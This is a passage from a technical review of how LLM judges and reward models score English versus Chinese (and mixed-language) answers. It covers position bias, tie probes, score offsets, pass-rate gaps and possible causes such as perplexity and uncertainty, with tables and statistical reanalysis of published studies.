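Judges can be equally inconsistent for different reasons. In mixed text, Gemini picked the first answer in 59.2% of judgments and the second in 39.6%. A gap that wide is possible only if Gemini chose whichever answer came first in nearly all of its inconsistent pairs. This position bias grows with language mixing. Claude becomes less consistent with mixing, but it picked the first and second answers almost equally often, so its inconsistent verdicts did not favour either position overall.

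Averaging over both orders removes Gemini's position bias from the measured English preference, but it also shrinks that preference. Suppose position alone decides 20% of a judge's English–Chinese pairs, and the judge picks English in 60% of the rest. In the pairs decided by position, each language wins once, so the judge picks English 58% of the time overall, and the measured preference is 16 points instead of 20. A tester should therefore also report the preference among pairs where the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

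Some newer models show an even larger difference between the languages when they answer exam questions themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through positions A to D and recorded the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. But DeepSeek-V4 had gaps of only 1.5 and 2.2, and Qwen3-32B had a slightly smaller gap in Chinese than in English.

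DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier when Li and colleagues switched on its extended reasoning mode. Extended reasoning may also help judges, but they need an output limit high enough to let them finish. Yin had to raise the limit for DeepSeek because it often wrote long reasoning before its verdict. With a lower limit, missing verdicts could have been recorded as failures.

### Comparing an answer with its own translation

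For the tie probes, Yin paired the better English answer to each LLMBar question with its Chinese translation and showed each judge every pair in both orders, which gave 838 verdicts per judge. The wins below are calculated from the published percentages. The last two columns show the results of a sign test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if a judge that picks a winner is equally likely to pick either language.

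| Judge | Ties | English wins | Chinese wins | English minus Chinese | p, all verdicts | p, half the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 22 | 126 | −12.4 points | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.6% | 6 | 31 | −3.0 points | below 0.001 | below 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 6 | 15 | −1.1 points | 0.08 | about 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 26 | 36 | −1.2 points | 0.25 | about 0.5 |

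The two orders of a pair are not independent here either. A judge that slightly favours the Chinese version will often pick it in both orders, and the test then counts one preference twice. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the second order adds no information. The true value lies between the two columns. A cleaner method is to reduce the two verdicts on each pair to one result (English, Chinese or neither) before testing.

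Yin concludes that the judges do not systematically prefer English and that, when they don't call a tie, they more often favour Chinese. The counts for all four judges support the first conclusion, but only those for Claude and GPT-4.1 mini support the second. DeepSeek and Gemini also picked Chinese more often, but their splits of 6 to 15 and 26 to 36 could easily be chance.

Even the two clear results may not show a preference for Chinese itself. The judges could be favouring translated text, the translator could have tidied up the answers, or GPT-4.1 mini could be favouring its own translations. Yin also doesn't state the language of the question in these probes. A judge might favour answers in the same language as the question, so a new test should use English questions for half the pairs and Chinese questions for the other half.

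### Why the two studies disagree

The tie option alone can determine whether a judge looks biased. Suppose a judge adds a small bonus $b$ to the English answer's score and declares a tie unless the two scores differ by more than a threshold $t$. If $q$ is the English answer's lead in quality before the bonus, the judge picks English when $q+b>t$ and Chinese when $q+b<-t$.

Suppose $b=0.2$ and $t=0.5$. On a tie probe, $q$ is zero, so the judge always calls a tie and shows no preference. If the tester removes the tie option, the same judge always picks English. As with Judge A in the rice example, a bonus this small changes a verdict between a right and a wrong answer only when the judge can hardly tell which is right.

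A forced choice on difficult exam questions will therefore reveal a slight lean that a test allowing ties would hide. This can explain why one study found a preference for English and the other did not. It can't explain why Claude and GPT-4.1 mini leaned towards Chinese, because a tie option cannot reverse a preference.

The reversal must come from the judges or from the answers. The two studies have no judge in common, and judges differ greatly in how they respond to language. Mahmood and colleagues had six models score the same software tasks out of 100 in eight languages, including Chinese. GPT-4o's scores were on average 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Because models differ this much, we can infer little about Claude from a result for Aya or M-Prometheus.

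GPT-4.1 mini, one of Yin's judges, leans towards Chinese in the tie probes. This fits Zhou, Resck and colleagues' finding that English is among the three languages it scores lowest when it grades answers one at a time.

The two studies also use different kinds of answers. An MMMLU answer is a short exam option, so the judge has to rely on subject knowledge, and one corrupted word can ruin the option. An LLMBar answer is a full reply, so translation has more room to change its tone or fluency. The likely translation faults also push each study towards the result it reported, because garbled MMMLU options make English look better and a translator that polishes full replies makes Chinese look better.

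A tester could settle the disagreement fairly easily by giving the same judges the same English–Chinese pairs, some equally good and some with one wrong answer, and running every pair with and without a tie option. For now, the best-supported result for English against Chinese is that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards machine-translated Chinese replies. Some judges, Aya in particular, probably do favour English when forced to choose, but the size of this bias against Chinese is unknown.

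### Newer judges and mixed-language answers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but there is little evidence on how these judge Chinese answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 2,156 English and 1,471 non-English comparisons between systems. On the scale where 0 is chance, Opus 5.5's agreement with the reference verdicts was 0.180 in English and 0.221 in other languages. GPT-6 Luna's was close to chance in both, at 0.047 and 0.045, and the other three judges' agreement was slightly higher in other languages than in English.

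These judges therefore show no general drop in reliability outside English. But the non-English group combines many languages, and the English and non-English comparisons used different questions, so the judges could be modestly less accurate in Chinese without it showing in these figures. The figures also don't measure whether the judges prefer answers in English.

Mixed-language answers have had even less attention. Yin compared mixed answers only with each other and found that judges became less accurate and less consistent. This doesn't show whether judges would score a mixed answer below a purely Chinese one. The nearest evidence is in *ChiEngMixBench*, for which Yang, Wang and Luo (2026) collected sentences containing an English term from Chinese technical forums and paired each with a version that used the Chinese term, much like 用 fine-tuning 提高准确率 and 用微调提高准确率 (both "use fine-tuning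 to improve accuracy").

Yang and colleagues measured the probability that nine open models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, assigned to both versions of 1,167 such sentences. After adjusting for length, they found that the version with the English term was more probable in only 5.6% to 19.9% of pairs, depending on the model. A judge that rewarded predictable text would thus tend to prefer pure Chinese, even where Chinese engineers write the English word. This is a weak basis for predicting judges' choices, because Zhou, Luo and colleagues found only a slight link between how predictable an answer was and whether the judge picked it.

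A tie probe could test this by comparing a mixed answer with its purely Chinese version. The question should be in Chinese and come from a field where both ways of writing are normal. Bilingual readers should first confirm that they find the two versions equally good. A judge that still picked the Chinese version more often would be penalising the mixing itself.

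## Scoring English and Chinese answers one at a time

Pass marks and rewards depend on the score an answer gets by itself, which a judge's choices between two answers predict poorly. Aya-Expanse-32B usually favoured English in the forced choices that Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave it, but it gave Chinese answers higher marks than English ones when Zhou, Resck and colleagues had it grade answers individually.

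### Measuring the score offset

The judge should grade the two versions of an answer in separate conversations, so that it never sees one while grading the other. For each item $i$, the tester subtracts the Chinese score from the English one, then averages the differences:

$$d_i = s_i^{\text{EN}} - s_i^{\text{ZH}}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

The score offset is the average difference $\bar d$, which is positive when English answers score higher on average. The formula on the right gives its 95% confidence interval, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of items.

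Working with differences makes the estimate more precise, because answers usually vary more in quality than in how a judge treats their language. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points in each language and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.65. The differences have a standard deviation of about 1.0, so 100 items give a margin of ±0.20 points. Treating the same scores as two unrelated samples would give ±0.33. An offset of 0.2 points therefore needs more than 100 paired items to be convincing, and 400 would reduce the margin to ±0.10. If the set includes a better and a worse answer to each question, the tester should report the offset for each kind separately, and average the two differences for each question before calculating an overall interval.

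The standard deviation is also worth reporting, because an offset of zero can mean either that the judge gives both versions the same score every time or that it scores English a point higher on half the items and a point lower on the other half. Adjusting the average would not correct the second kind of judge.

The grading scale has to look the same in both languages. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) changed only the order of the grade descriptions in the prompt, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and GPT-4.1's from 0.66 to 0.51 on one dataset. GPT-4o's correlations moved by no more than about 0.03. A Chinese prompt that replaced 1–5 with the school grades 差, 及格, 中, 良 and 优 ("poor" to "excellent") would therefore add a second possible cause for any difference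 in scores.

Finally, the tester chooses a pass mark $T$ and calculates the share of answers in each language that score at least $T$. The offset doesn't determine these shares. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers in both languages, giving 30 of them a 3 in Chinese and a 2 in English, and scores the rest identically. The offset is −0.3, but with a pass mark of 4 the same number pass in each language. If those 30 answers instead get a 4 in Chinese and a 3 in English, the offset is still −0.3, but 30 more answers pass in Chinese than in English.

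### Eight evaluators in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on M-RewardBench and its English original. They scored about 100 answers per language in each of four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (which includes adversarial questions), Reasoning and Safety. Each answer was the rejected (worse) one from its pair. The judges' instructions didn't define the grades from 1 to 5.

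The table gives the average scores for Chinese and English, in that order. The last column is the average of the four differences, English minus Chinese.

| Evaluator | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety | English minus Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges, 1 to 5** | | | | | |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 4.61 / 4.42 | 4.43 / 4.16 | 4.07 / 3.83 | 3.16 / 2.94 | −0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 3.60 / 3.40 | 3.40 / 3.14 | 3.16 / 3.08 | 2.40 / 2.26 | −0.17 |
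| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.02 / 3.87 | 3.43 / 3.01 | 3.68 / 3.53 | 2.72 / 2.72 | −0.18 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 2.96 / 3.18 | 2.66 / 3.01 | 2.98 / 3.04 | 2.08 / 2.43 | +0.25 |
| **Reward models, standardised** | | | | | |
| URM-LLaMA-8B | 0.67 / 0.71 | −1.08 / −1.49 | 1.08 / 0.67 | −1.34 / −1.10 | −0.14 |
| BTRM-Qwen-7B | −0.05 / 0.58 | −0.08 / 0.18 | −0.02 / −0.12 | −3.10 / −2.47 | +0.36 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.83 | −1.49 / −2.29 | −0.31 |
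| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 0.09 / −0.21 | −0.90 / −2.09 | 0.19 / 0.05 | −2.18 / −2.72 | −0.54 |

The table gives the reward models' figures in standard deviations, not points. The paper describes the standardisation in two conflicting ways, but each model's 92 averages, one for each language in each category, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which shows that the averages were standardised. A difference of 1 in the table therefore means one standard deviation of those averages, which is less than one standard deviation of the scores for individual answers.

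Across the four judges, Chinese answers average 3.33 and English answers 3.25, but this 0.08 gap combines larger gaps in opposite directions. Aya, Qwen and Llama score Chinese higher by about 0.2 points, while M-Prometheus scores English higher in every category, by about 0.2 points overall. M-Prometheus is also the only one of the four trained specifically for multilingual judging.

The reward models differ just as much. Skywork-LLaMA scores Chinese higher in all four categories. BTRM-Qwen scores English higher in three, and in those three it gives Chinese the lowest average of the 23 languages, even though it is built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. URM scores each language higher in two categories, and Skywork-Gemma scores English clearly higher only in Reasoning.

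For every evaluator, Zhou, Resck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all 23 languages have the same average score (p < 0.001), but they did not test English against Chinese. If the judges' paired differences have a standard deviation of about 1 point, each judge's overall offset has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so all four offsets are probably real. The margin for a single category is about ±0.2, so M-Prometheus's 0.06-point lead for English in Reasoning could easily be noise.

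The study's main finding is that evaluators score languages with less training data more generously. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tend to come near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. This pattern is less useful for predicting how an evaluator will score English relative to Chinese. A poster on an earlier version of the work, *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), highlights a mean correlation of 0.53 between evaluators' language averages on Chat-Hard. Over all four categories, the correlations on the poster average only 0.31. BTRM-Qwen and Skywork-LLaMA have one of the strongest correlations, at 0.77, yet one favours English over Chinese and the other does the reverse.

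The researchers then repeated the Safety and Chat-Hard tests with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are newer than the original judges but well behind the strongest models of late 2026. English was among the three lowest-scoring languages for both judges in both categories, and Chinese never was. Both judges therefore gave the rejected Chinese answers higher average scores than the rejected English ones. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B, so the difference between Chinese and English is smaller than that.

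### How many answers pass a common mark

To see how these shifts affect a filter, Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one pass mark per evaluator and category at the median score, so that about half of all answers passed. They compared pass rates across languages. With the reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates reached 43 percentage points. This figure appears to be an average over the four reward models on Chat-Hard, so some individual gaps must be wider. For the two newer judges, the gaps ranged from 14 to 33 points.

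These gaps are between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 23 languages, and Chinese is rarely either. In the paper's example, Skywork-LLaMA accepted 23% of the English Safety answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The paper doesn't give the acceptance rate for Chinese, but its other figures allow an estimate. Language accounts for 9.3% of the variance in this model's Safety scores. Based on this and the 23 language averages, the standard deviation of individual scores within one language is about 1.5 of the table's units. The Chinese average is 0.78 units below the average for all languages, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the model would accept about 30% of the Chinese answers.

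The same calculation gives 67% for Ukrainian, which matches the published rate, and 19% for English, which is slightly too low. The gap between Chinese and English in this example is therefore probably around 10 points, not 44. It would be larger on Chat-Hard, where the calculation gives 28% for Chinese and 8% for English. With BTRM-Qwen as the Safety filter, the advantage reverses, with estimates of 22% for Chinese and 33% for English. A team that switched from the other reward model to BTRM-Qwen could therefore start letting through too much English instead of too much Chinese.

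Correcting each language's average narrows such gaps without closing them, because the scores also differ in spread.

### Accuracy was high but not equal

Zhou, Resck and colleagues stress that the usual quality check, the share of pairs that an evaluator ranks correctly, does not detect these gaps. That is true of a constant offset like Judge A's. They also describe accuracy as high and consistent across languages, which is too generous for English and Chinese.

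| Evaluator | Chat, English | Chat, Chinese | Safety, English | Safety, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse | 81.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 93.0% | 89.4% | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 87.6% | 85.0% | 83.9% | 78.6% |
| M-Prometheus | 91.6% | 89.2% | 77.6% | 76.6% |
| URM-LLaMA | 97% | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| BTRM-Qwen | 98% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Skywork-Gemma | 88% | 84% | 93% | 83% |
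| Skywork-LLaMA | 99% | 91% | 93% | 85% |

Every evaluator was more accurate in English in both categories. The average accuracy gap was about 3 points for the judges and 8 for the reward models. Many of these figures are based on only about 100 items, so a gap of a few points in any one comparison is weak evidence, but English is unlikely to have led in all 16 comparisons by chance. Faulty translations may explain part of the gap.

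The study may also understate the gaps between the judges' accuracy in English and in Chinese. It counted a pair as correctly ranked when the accepted answer scored at least as high as the rejected one, so a judge that gave both answers a 4 got full credit. Such ties are common on a five-grade scale. If a judge is less able to tell Chinese answers apart, it will give more ties in Chinese, and counting them as correct will hide some of its difficulty. Counting each tie as half correct would avoid this.

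### What the rejected answers leave open

Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only rejected answers because good ones tend to cluster at the top of the scale, where differences between languages would disappear. The choice is reasonable for detecting a difference, but it makes the difference hard to interpret. A high score for a bad Chinese answer could mean that the judge marks all Chinese answers generously, or that it failed to recognise the answer as bad, as Judge C did in the rice example.

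A translator that fixed the fault, as in the Everest example, would produce the same result. Nobody has counted how often this happened in the Chinese part of M-RewardBench.

The judges' grading instructions changed language along with the question and answer, so the table also can't show whether a judge favours Chinese answers or gives higher marks whenever its instructions are in Chinese. The reward models received no instructions, so this second problem doesn't affect their scores.

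### Judges' scores for reference answers

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by contrast, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges the reference answers from five parallel datasets covering reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, dialogue and summarisation. The judges either called each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. The instructions were always in English and named the language of the answer, so this test avoids one of the confusions in the 23-language study.

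Reference answers should ideally all get a 5, but the judges' average grades were lower. GPT-4o's average grade across all languages was 4.57 for reading comprehension, 3.66 for mathematics and 3.07 for summarisation. Some of the low grades may be fair, since reference summaries are not always good. Fu and Liu average the grades over all languages in each dataset, so their results do not show whether Chinese answers scored higher or lower than English ones.

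Their main measure is agreement between languages, which they calculate as Fleiss' kappa. It treats each language as a separate examiner and corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two languages get the same verdict on the same item. $P_e$ is how often they would match if the verdicts were shuffled at random.

Fu and Liu's reported average of about 0.3 is too high. The 50 values they publish average 0.21 (0.24 for the correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for the grades), and only GPT-4o comes close to 0.3.

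In this study, a judge can have a low kappa even if its verdicts rarely change between languages. When a judge calls nearly every answer correct, its verdicts in two languages will nearly always match by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down. Aya called 96.9% of the reading-comprehension answers correct, and its kappa was 0.30. The kappa formula implies that its verdicts in two randomly chosen languages matched about 95.7% of the time. GPT-3.5's verdicts matched slightly more often, about 96.1% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14.

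Kappa also doesn't show which language gets the higher grades. A judge that always graded Chinese answers one point lower could get the same kappa as a judge whose grades varied at random. Kappa also counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. If the individual grades are available, the paired difference between the English and Chinese grades is a better measure.

The dialogue dataset is the most relevant to Chinese because it covers only English, Chinese, Italian and German. Its average kappa for grades was 0.22, so the disagreement is not confined to languages with little training data. Asking for a short explanation along with the grade helped a little. In reading comprehension, it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 with general instructions, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with a detailed description of each grade.

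### Are Chinese scores squeezed towards the middle?

Evaluators rank Chinese answers less accurately while often scoring the bad ones higher, possibly because a judge that can't easily tell good Chinese answers from bad ones keeps its scores near the middle of the scale. Good answers would then lose points in Chinese and bad answers would gain them. No study has tested this hypothesis directly for English and Chinese.

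Let $q$ be the score an answer deserves, $m$ the middle of the scale and $c$ a number between 0 and 1. If the judge is accurate in English and compresses its scores in Chinese, then

$$s^{\text{EN}} = q, \qquad s^{\text{ZH}} = m + c\,(q-m), \qquad d = (1-c)(q-m).$$

The difference $d$ is positive for good answers and negative for bad ones. The invented scores below illustrate compression, with $m=3$ and $c=0.6$, and two other explanations, that the judge overlooks some errors in Chinese or that it scores everything higher in Chinese.

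| | English | Chinese, compressed | Chinese, errors overlooked | Chinese, everything higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Bad answer | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

All three explanations predict the same score for the bad answer, so the 23-language study can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the good answer, which should score lower in Chinese than in English under compression, the same if the judge only overlooks errors, and higher if the judge is generous to everything. M-RewardBench already pairs every rejected answer with an accepted one, so a researcher could run this test without collecting new data.

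The pass mark can change which language a filter appears to favour. With a mark of 4, the compressed judge in the table rejects a good Chinese answer whose English version passes, so the filter would appear biased against Chinese. With a mark of 2.2, the same judge accepts a bad Chinese answer whose English version fails, and the filter would appear biased in favour of Chinese.

Some of the existing evidence fits compression. After adjusting for each language's average, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that the reward models' scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, compared with between 4.88 and 5.39 for Chinese. These figures cover only rejected answers, and a wider spread can come from noise as well as from better discrimination. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles? (2026)* describes a check in which Gemma 3 27B graded the same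 answers in their original languages and in English translation. Zulu answers received more extreme grades in English translation, as compression would predict. For languages with more training data, the two sets of grades were similar, which suggests that any compression in Chinese may be mild.

Other results count against it. In *MuRating* (2025), GPT-4o scored translated texts in Arabic and Spanish from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged 20 runs for each text. The scores differed most between the languages for texts of middling quality, from about 3 to 6, and were fairly stable at both ends. Compression should do the reverse and leave the middle alone. (The texts were candidates for a training set, not answers to questions, and the experiment did not include Chinese.)

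BTRM-Qwen is another problem for the compression explanation. Its accuracy is 7 to 8 points lower in Chinese, so compression should raise its scores for bad Chinese answers. Instead, it scores them well below bad English answers in Chat and Safety. Compression could still be present, but something else must also be lowering its Chinese scores. M-Prometheus also scores bad English answers higher, but its accuracy gap is the smallest of the eight, so compression should affect its scores less.

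Overlooked errors are a serious rival explanation. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports how often 15 models flagged an error in medical texts. UltraMedical 8B flagged errors in 42–55% of texts in the English datasets but only 27–32% in the Chinese and Japanese ones. A judge with that habit would score bad Chinese answers too high without lowering the scores of good ones. However, the datasets contain different texts, so the drop may have causes other than language. The habit also isn't universal, since seven of the 15 models, on average, flagged too much in some datasets and too little in others.

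The cause probably differs between evaluators. Overlooked errors or general generosity could explain the scores from Aya, Qwen and Llama without any compression, but explaining BTRM-Qwen's scores requires a shift against Chinese, whatever other effects are present. A test should therefore report the offset for good and bad answers separately for each evaluator. It should also use a scale that extends above the scores given to good English answers, because a judge that gives the English answer the top score of 5 cannot score the Chinese one higher.

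### Translating only the answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of the answer's language. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures, each with questions in its own language, and an evaluator has to pick the best of four answers. In a separate test, they kept 100 questions per language about everyday cultural knowledge unchanged and had reward models score the answer to each in ten languages.

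They turned each difference in score, $\Delta$, between the translated answer and the one in the question's language into a measure of consistency:

$$\text{consistency} = e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

Equal scores give 1, and larger differences give values closer to 0. The constant $k$ sets how quickly the value falls. With $k=1$, a difference of one point gives 0.37 and a difference of two gives 0.14. Reward models use different scales, so with the same $k$, a model can look consistent merely because its scores are small numbers.

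Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent when the question was in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues describe two other models, GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-gemma2-2B, as biased towards English. They suspect that each model's behaviour reflects the main language of its training data, since the Skywork model is built on Qwen and the other two on Llama and Gemma. They plot the consistency values without listing them, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

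The formula uses the absolute value of $\Delta$, so it doesn't show which answer scored higher. If the description "biased towards English" rests on these consistency values, it means that the two models are most consistent with English questions. A model could be perfectly consistent with English questions because it gives the English and Chinese answers the same score, in which case it wouldn't be favouring English.

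Zhang and colleagues also note that the score always drops when the question and answer are in different languages, because reward models normally train on pairs in a single language. They consider this a fault because some users want a reply in another language. Part of the drop may still be a justified penalty for answering in the wrong language, so a low consistency value does not by itself show bias.

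In the top ten of their main ranking, all seven judges did 3 to 14 points better on the Chinese questions than on the English ones, while all three reward models did 1 to 6 points better on the English ones. The Chinese and English questions are not translations of each other, so these differences don't measure a gap in accuracy between the languages. But the judges and reward models faced the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain why the two groups went opposite ways. The pattern agrees with the larger drop in accuracy that reward models showed on M-RewardBench. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the judges did unusually badly on the English questions about idioms.

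The CARB test would show whether judges favour English answers over Chinese ones if the tester kept the sign of $\Delta$ and scored every combination of question and answer language, as in the four-row design described earlier.

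## Why the language of an answer changes its score

Language-model evaluators can be biased in opposite directions, and an explanation of language bias has to account for both. Skywork-LLaMA scores bad Chinese answers above bad English ones, while BTRM-Qwen usually does the reverse. Possible causes are the evaluator's familiarity with the wording, its uncertainty about the language, its training data, and the topic of the answer. Translationese is another possible cause, though the evidence for it in Chinese is weak. Several causes may act at once, but each leads to a prediction that a tester can check.

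### Familiar wording

A language model gives every token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the text before it. The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) of an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ adds up the model's surprise at each one, and *perplexity* turns the average surprise back into an ordinary number:

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{NLL}/T}$$

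If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the NLL is 4.16 and the perplexity is 2.83, equivalent to a choice among about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Every extra token raises the NLL, but perplexity does not depend directly on length.

Most models are trained on more English than any other language, so a judge that rewards predictable text would tend to favour English. To test this, Zhou, Luo and colleagues had each judge answer the exam questions freely, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the right and wrong options in the judge's own style, and measured the perplexity of the words that carried the answer. They then compared the difference in log perplexity between two options with the strength of the judge's preference, measured as the difference between the log probabilities of the verdicts "1" and "2".

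Judges tended to prefer the option with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable text, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squared, those figures mean that perplexity accounts for just 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Some of that may not be bias, because a judge that can identify the right answer will give it low perplexity and also pick it. Measurement noise, by contrast, weakens the correlation. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 produced "the action is apart from its effects, morally permissible", and such clumsy grammar raises perplexity regardless of the answer's merits.

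The researchers then asked whether language matters beyond perplexity. They pooled English–English pairs with English–Chinese pairs and fitted two regressions, one with perplexity alone and one that also had a term for language:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{ppl} + \gamma\,[\text{the pair includes Chinese}]$$

Here $y$ is the preference for the first answer, $\Delta\text{ppl}$ is the difference in log perplexity, and the bracketed term is either 1 or 0. Adding the language term raised $R^2$, the share of variation the regression explains, much less for Chinese than for Yoruba.

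The bias can be large even when the rise in $R^2$ is small. Suppose half the pairs include Chinese, and language shifts the judge towards English by 0.3 standard deviations in those pairs. The language term then explains only about 2% of the variation, but a judge that would otherwise split its picks evenly picks English about 62% of the time, 24 points more often than Chinese. A tester should therefore look at $\gamma$ itself. For M-Prometheus, Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more inclined to pick an English answer when its rival was in Chinese than when its rival was also in English. Familiarity, at least as they measured it, therefore doesn't fully explain that judge's preference for English.

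In question answering, models show a related bias towards documents in the language of the question. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) likewise reports only limited evidence that perplexity causes this bias.

A simple test for the effect of familiarity is to have the judge score two equally good Chinese wordings of each answer, one more predictable than the other. Both wordings are in Chinese because tokenizers divide Chinese and English differently, which makes perplexities hard to compare between the two languages. If the more predictable wording doesn't score higher, familiarity is unlikely to explain a low score for Chinese.

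### Uncertainty about the language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues propose nearly the opposite mechanism, in which a model with more uncertainty about what good text looks like in a language may apply a lower standard and give higher scores. They used the base model underlying each reward model to measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each rejected answer, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. Across the 23 languages, average NLL and average score had a correlation of 0.81.

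That figure comes from averaging over all four reward models and all four categories before calculating the correlation, which hides a lot of disagreement. The 16 separate correlations average 0.38, and two of the four for Reasoning are negative.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues use summed NLL instead of perplexity. They argue that a model assigns lower probability to text in an unfamiliar language and that the tokenizer also splits the same content into more pieces, so dividing by the number of tokens would cancel the effect they want to measure. The figures below are for URM-LLaMA's base model, and the last column is the first divided by the second.

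| Language | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Implied tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 |

In this table, almost the entire difference between Hebrew and English is the number of tokens, so a reward model that gave higher scores to longer token sequences would produce the same correlation. The argument is still sound in principle, since the probability of a whole text is a fair measure when the content is the same.

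The per-token values also look wrong. A model guessing at random from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would average 11.8, so 33.5 is far worse than guessing. The calculation or the units probably contain a mistake, and the summed NLL for this model may mostly reflect the number of tokens.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues next fitted regressions of the form

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{NLL} + \gamma_{\text{language}} + \varepsilon$$

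and compared them with versions that had only the NLL or only the language. Adding language to NLL improved the fit significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category. The balance between the two varied widely. In Chat-Hard, NLL alone explained 16.1% of the variation in BTRM-Qwen's scores and language alone 4.0%, while for Skywork-LLaMA the figures were 1.4% and 16.5%.

If uncertainty about individual answers were the cause, answers that are harder to predict should also score higher within a single language. The table shows the average slope of score against NLL from separate regressions for each language.

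| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | +0.20 | +0.81 | +0.91 | +0.15 |
| Skywork-Gemma | −0.09 | −0.88 | +1.97 | +0.72 |
| Skywork-LLaMA | −0.92 | −1.73 | +1.62 | +1.62 |
| URM-LLaMA | −1.38 | −1.33 | +0.37 | +1.12 |

The slope changes sign between categories for three of the four models, and the researchers conclude that the difficulty of individual answers can't explain the bias. The test is less decisive than it looks, because within one language an answer's summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends heavily on its length. The slopes may only show that these models score long bad answers higher in Reasoning and Safety, and lower in Chat.

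A measure that doesn't involve token probabilities gives better support for the uncertainty account. The researchers had two judges, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, assess each answer five times, and calculated how much the five assessments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher average scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Erratic judging could produce this pattern without lowered expectations. If an answer deserves a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge can only err upwards, so an erratic judge will give bad answers higher averages.

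For URM-LLaMA, the researchers used the disagreement among its scores for five attributes. On individual answers, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.92 with the overall score, so it may largely duplicate that score and is weaker evidence.

Whatever the mechanism, uncertainty predicts only a small shift for Chinese, because English and Chinese had the lowest NLL of the 23 languages under three of the four base models. Under Gemma, the lowest two were English and Spanish. Skywork-LLaMA's scores fit this prediction well. Its average score is lowest for English and next lowest for Chinese, and the gap between them is only about a quarter of the gap between English and Greek, its highest-scoring language. BTRM-Qwen also gives English and Chinese its lowest averages, but it scores Chinese below English, which uncertainty doesn't explain.

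To test a particular judge, one can grade both versions of each answer several times with some randomness switched on. Let $u$ be the spread of the grades for one version. The content of the answer cancels out of the paired difference:

$$s^{\text{ZH}} - s^{\text{EN}} = b + \beta\,(u^{\text{ZH}} - u^{\text{EN}}) + \varepsilon$$

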